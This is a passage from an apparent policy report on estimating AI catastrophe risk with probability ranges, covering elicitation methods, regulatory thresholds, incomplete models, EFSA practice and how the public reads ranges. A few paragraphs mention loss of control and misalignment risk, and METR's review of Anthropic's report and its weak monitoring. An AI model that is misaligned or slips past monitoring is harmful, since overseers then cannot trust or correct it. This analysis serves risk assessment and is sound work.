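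*Elicitation for sets of probabilities and distributions*, by Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, keeps an ordinary scoring rule for single numbers and asks which single forecasts the expert would accept. An expert who uses E-admissibility accepts exactly the probabilities in their set. One who uses maximality also accepts any values in the gaps, so an expert whose set contains only 0.1% and 2% would appear to include everything in between. An expert who follows the worst-case rule names a single number, which under the Brier score is the value in their range nearest to 50%. For a range of 0.1% to 2%, they would say 2%. The method can therefore recover the range only if the reviewer knows which rule the expert follows.

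Either method might help reveal what experts really think, and reviewers could use the first to reward good forecasts on short-range questions. They could not use it to reward a correct forecast of extinction, because nobody would be alive to pay the reward.

### Comparing bounds with a threshold

Touzet and colleagues describe a scheme in which developers would model the risks of their systems, independent experts would audit the models, and regulators would compare the results with a preset tolerance before certifying a system. The tolerance might be, for example, a 1 in 10,000 (0.01%) chance of catastrophe over ten years.

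| Range for the risk | Position | If the developer must show safety | If the regulator must show danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% to 0.005% | Wholly below | Approve | Approve |
| 0.001% to 0.1% | Straddling | Refuse | Approve |
| 0.1% to 2% | Wholly above | Refuse | Refuse |

The burden of proof matters only in the middle row, but most honest ranges for the probability of AI catastrophe are wide enough to fall there. Whoever carries the burden has the stronger reason to pay for research, because only a narrower range will help them. Developers know most about their own systems, which is a good argument for giving them the burden, though doing so may mean holding back a safe system because nobody can prove it is safe. Putting the burden on the regulator seems worse, since a developer could then keep a dangerous system on the market by limiting the evidence of its risks.

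A threshold also needs to specify a time period. Even the sceptics' median estimate, about 0.013% per decade, slightly exceeds a limit of 1 in 10,000 per decade. The same estimate is about 1 in 77,000 per year, which is well below a limit of 1 in 10,000 per year.

A threshold can disagree with an expected-loss calculation too. With δ₀ at 0.1%, spending nothing has the lowest expected loss in the running case, although the risk is ten times the threshold. Even unlimited spending would only halve the risk, so no budget could meet the threshold. A regulator who enforced it would have to stop the technology, which isn't one of the three policies. The two methods can disagree because an expected-loss calculation only ranks the available policies, and the best of them may still exceed the threshold.

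### When a model leaves scenarios out

Most AI risk models cover only some of the ways a catastrophe could happen. Jackson and colleagues report the workshop's view that many of them may therefore give only lower bounds on the risk. A lower bound does little harm when an analyst is looking for the most dangerous pathway or comparing safeguards, but approving a system requires an upper bound.

Suppose a model covers cyberattacks and biological weapons but leaves out loss of control, and gives a total risk of 0.006%. That is below a threshold of 1 in 10,000 (0.01%), but a regulator can't approve the system on this basis because the missing scenario could add any amount. If the total were 0.02%, the regulator could refuse approval without knowing anything about loss of control, provided the modeler hadn't exaggerated the risk from the other scenarios. An incomplete model with pessimistic inputs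 might give a total that is too high or too low.

Turning the 0.006% into an upper bound requires adding an allowance for everything the model omits. If there is a 1% chance that the model is badly wrong, and up to a 1% chance of catastrophe if it is, the allowance is 0.01%, which uses up the whole tolerance. A much smaller allowance would be hard to defend for a technology this new. For thresholds this strict, estimates alone probably can't justify approval.

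Touzet and colleagues examined nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and found that all five combine probabilistic assessment with deterministic guarantees against unacceptable events. They want AI developers to do the same, but acknowledge that today's systems are too opaque to support strong guarantees, and call for research into AI whose safety people can verify.

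Using several models can help with other decisions. Jackson and colleagues point out that two models may give different estimates of a risk but the same answer on which measures reduce it most. In the running case, a model that puts δ₀ at 0.6% and one that puts it at 25% both rank a 15% budget first, a 5% budget second and no spending last. A government choosing among those budgets wouldn't need to decide which model was right.

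Agreement between models is reassuring only if they could have disagreed. Those two share Jones's cost accounting, and at a δ₀ of 1%, counting the cost in all ten years reverses the order. Jackson and colleagues also suggest averaging models, as weather forecasters do with Bayesian model averaging, which gives more weight to models that have predicted well. No such record exists for AI catastrophe, so the weights can't be calculated, and averaging would bring back the problem of how to pool the experts' judgments. Reporting each model's result separately would at least show which assumption causes the disagreement.

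### What regulators and companies do now

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks the companies that sign it to estimate and model the systemic risks of their most advanced systems. Jackson and colleagues note that the Code calls for "state of the art" methods without defining them. Companies could therefore choose a single probability, a range or a verbal rating, and outsiders would find the results hard to compare.

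California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, is more specific about harm. As Jackson and colleagues summarise it, developers must set and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk, and publish their assessments and mitigation plans. A catastrophic risk is one that could plausibly contribute to an event causing more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. The definition sets no minimum probability for such an event. Its harm threshold is also far below a global catastrophe, so an analyst shouldn't enter an estimate made for SB 53 as δ₀.

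Companies' own thresholds mostly concern what a system can do. In their January 2026 report on cyber risks, Jackson and colleagues give examples, including automating attacks on well-defended targets and giving "meaningful uplift" to a low-skilled attacker. Meta instead starts from outcomes, such as widespread economic damage from scams. Jackson and colleagues find that many of the thresholds are only weakly linked to evidence. They want numerical thresholds that also account for uncertainty, so people can tell when a system is getting close to one.

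In its risk report, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, judged that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July 2026. A reader can't tell from this verbal level whether the risk is above or below 1 in 10,000. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the claim in October 2026. Its best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities rather than because of safeguards or alignment training.

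METR also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. In effect, METR accepted the central estimate but doubted the upper bound, which is the figure to compare with a safety threshold. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so someone auditing only the public report would have missed this. Workshop participants proposed giving trusted technical bodies more detail than the public gets, and thought that no organisation should audit a developer it sells services to.

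EFSA's guidance comes closer to the methods described here because it officially includes probability bounds as an option, although Kutej and Rass leave p-boxes and imprecise probability out of their core list of methods that risk managers commonly use. For example, an assessor might say there is at most a 5% chance that more than 100 infected animals will enter the EU in a year, without giving a full distribution. Every EFSA assessment must state which sources of uncertainty the assessors found and how much those sources affect the conclusion.

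Benford and colleagues separate the assessors' job of analysing uncertainty from the decision makers' job of deciding what to do about it. They warn assessors against words such as "negligible" and "safe", which imply a judgement about how much risk is acceptable. By that standard, an AI company that calls its own risk "low" is acting as both assessor and decision maker.

EFSA can also build caution into standard procedures. In chemical safety, for example, assessors often use a default factor of 100 to allow for differences between species and between individuals. They check that a procedure is cautious enough when they adopt it, so they don't have to check again for every product. AI has no comparable procedure, so assessors have to examine every source of uncertainty each time.

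EFSA might not accept the range for δ₀. Its *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* discourages giving a range for a quantity without saying how likely the quantity is to lie inside it, because such a range has no defined meaning. But an EFSA tutorial allows a range of probabilities as the answer to a question such as "Will AI cause human extinction within ten years?". So 0.1% to 2% is acceptable as an approximate probability of extinction, but not as a range for an unknown quantity δ₀, unless the analyst adds a probability that δ₀ lies within it. An analyst who uses a credal set deliberately omits that probability, and should explain what the endpoints mean.

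### How people read a range

Studies reviewed in *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* give mixed evidence on whether a range makes its source look evasive. In early research on environmental health risks, most participants took a discussion of ranges as a sign that the government was honest. In a follow-up, as many participants disagreed with this as agreed, and about a third thought that discussing ranges made the government seem less competent. A later study that reanalysed this work found that 25% to 49% of participants took ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8% to 20% took them as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence.

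People's reactions to a range may depend on their education. When researchers showed small focus groups a confidence interval for the benefit of mammography, women in the less-educated groups were confused and trusted the information less, while those in the more-educated groups generally wanted patients to see it. Very wide ranges might also reduce trust, but *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* describes conflicting evidence and finds that reactions differ between countries. It is unclear how people would react to a range like 0.1% to 2%, whose top is 20 times its bottom.

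Replacing the numbers with words would be worse, because people interpret terms such as "unlikely" very differently. But people can also interpret the same range differently. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* cites research in which people's existing beliefs about climate change or gun laws influenced which values within a range they thought most likely. Similarly, a sceptic might read 0.1% to 2% as "about 0.1%", while a worried reader might read it as "about 2%". In the running case, the sceptic would use the same report to justify spending nothing that the worried reader would use to justify spending 15% of GDP.

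Comparisons with familiar events may help readers understand a probability range. Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, explain a range of 25% to 50% as between the chance of two heads in two coin tosses and the chance of one head in one toss. The range for δ₀ runs from about the chance of ten heads in a row to slightly more than the chance of six in a row. Wilson and colleagues also recommend rating the knowledge behind a probability as strong, moderate or weak. Lohn's extra questions about the evidence for and against catastrophe could help an analyst choose the rating.

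EFSA's *Reporting uncertainty analysis* advises assessors to state the overall result for the uncertainties they have quantified and then describe those they haven't. A report on the running case might read: "We put the probability that AI causes human extinction within ten years, without mitigation, at 0.1% to 2%. The evidence is weak, and we don't consider any value in the range more likely than another. Spending nothing is the best of the three policies if the probability is below 0.29%, and spending 15% of GDP is the best if it is above 0.57%. These thresholds count only one year of mitigation costs. If we counted all ten years, spending nothing would be the best policy throughout the range. We have not allowed for the possibility that safety spending slows economic growth."
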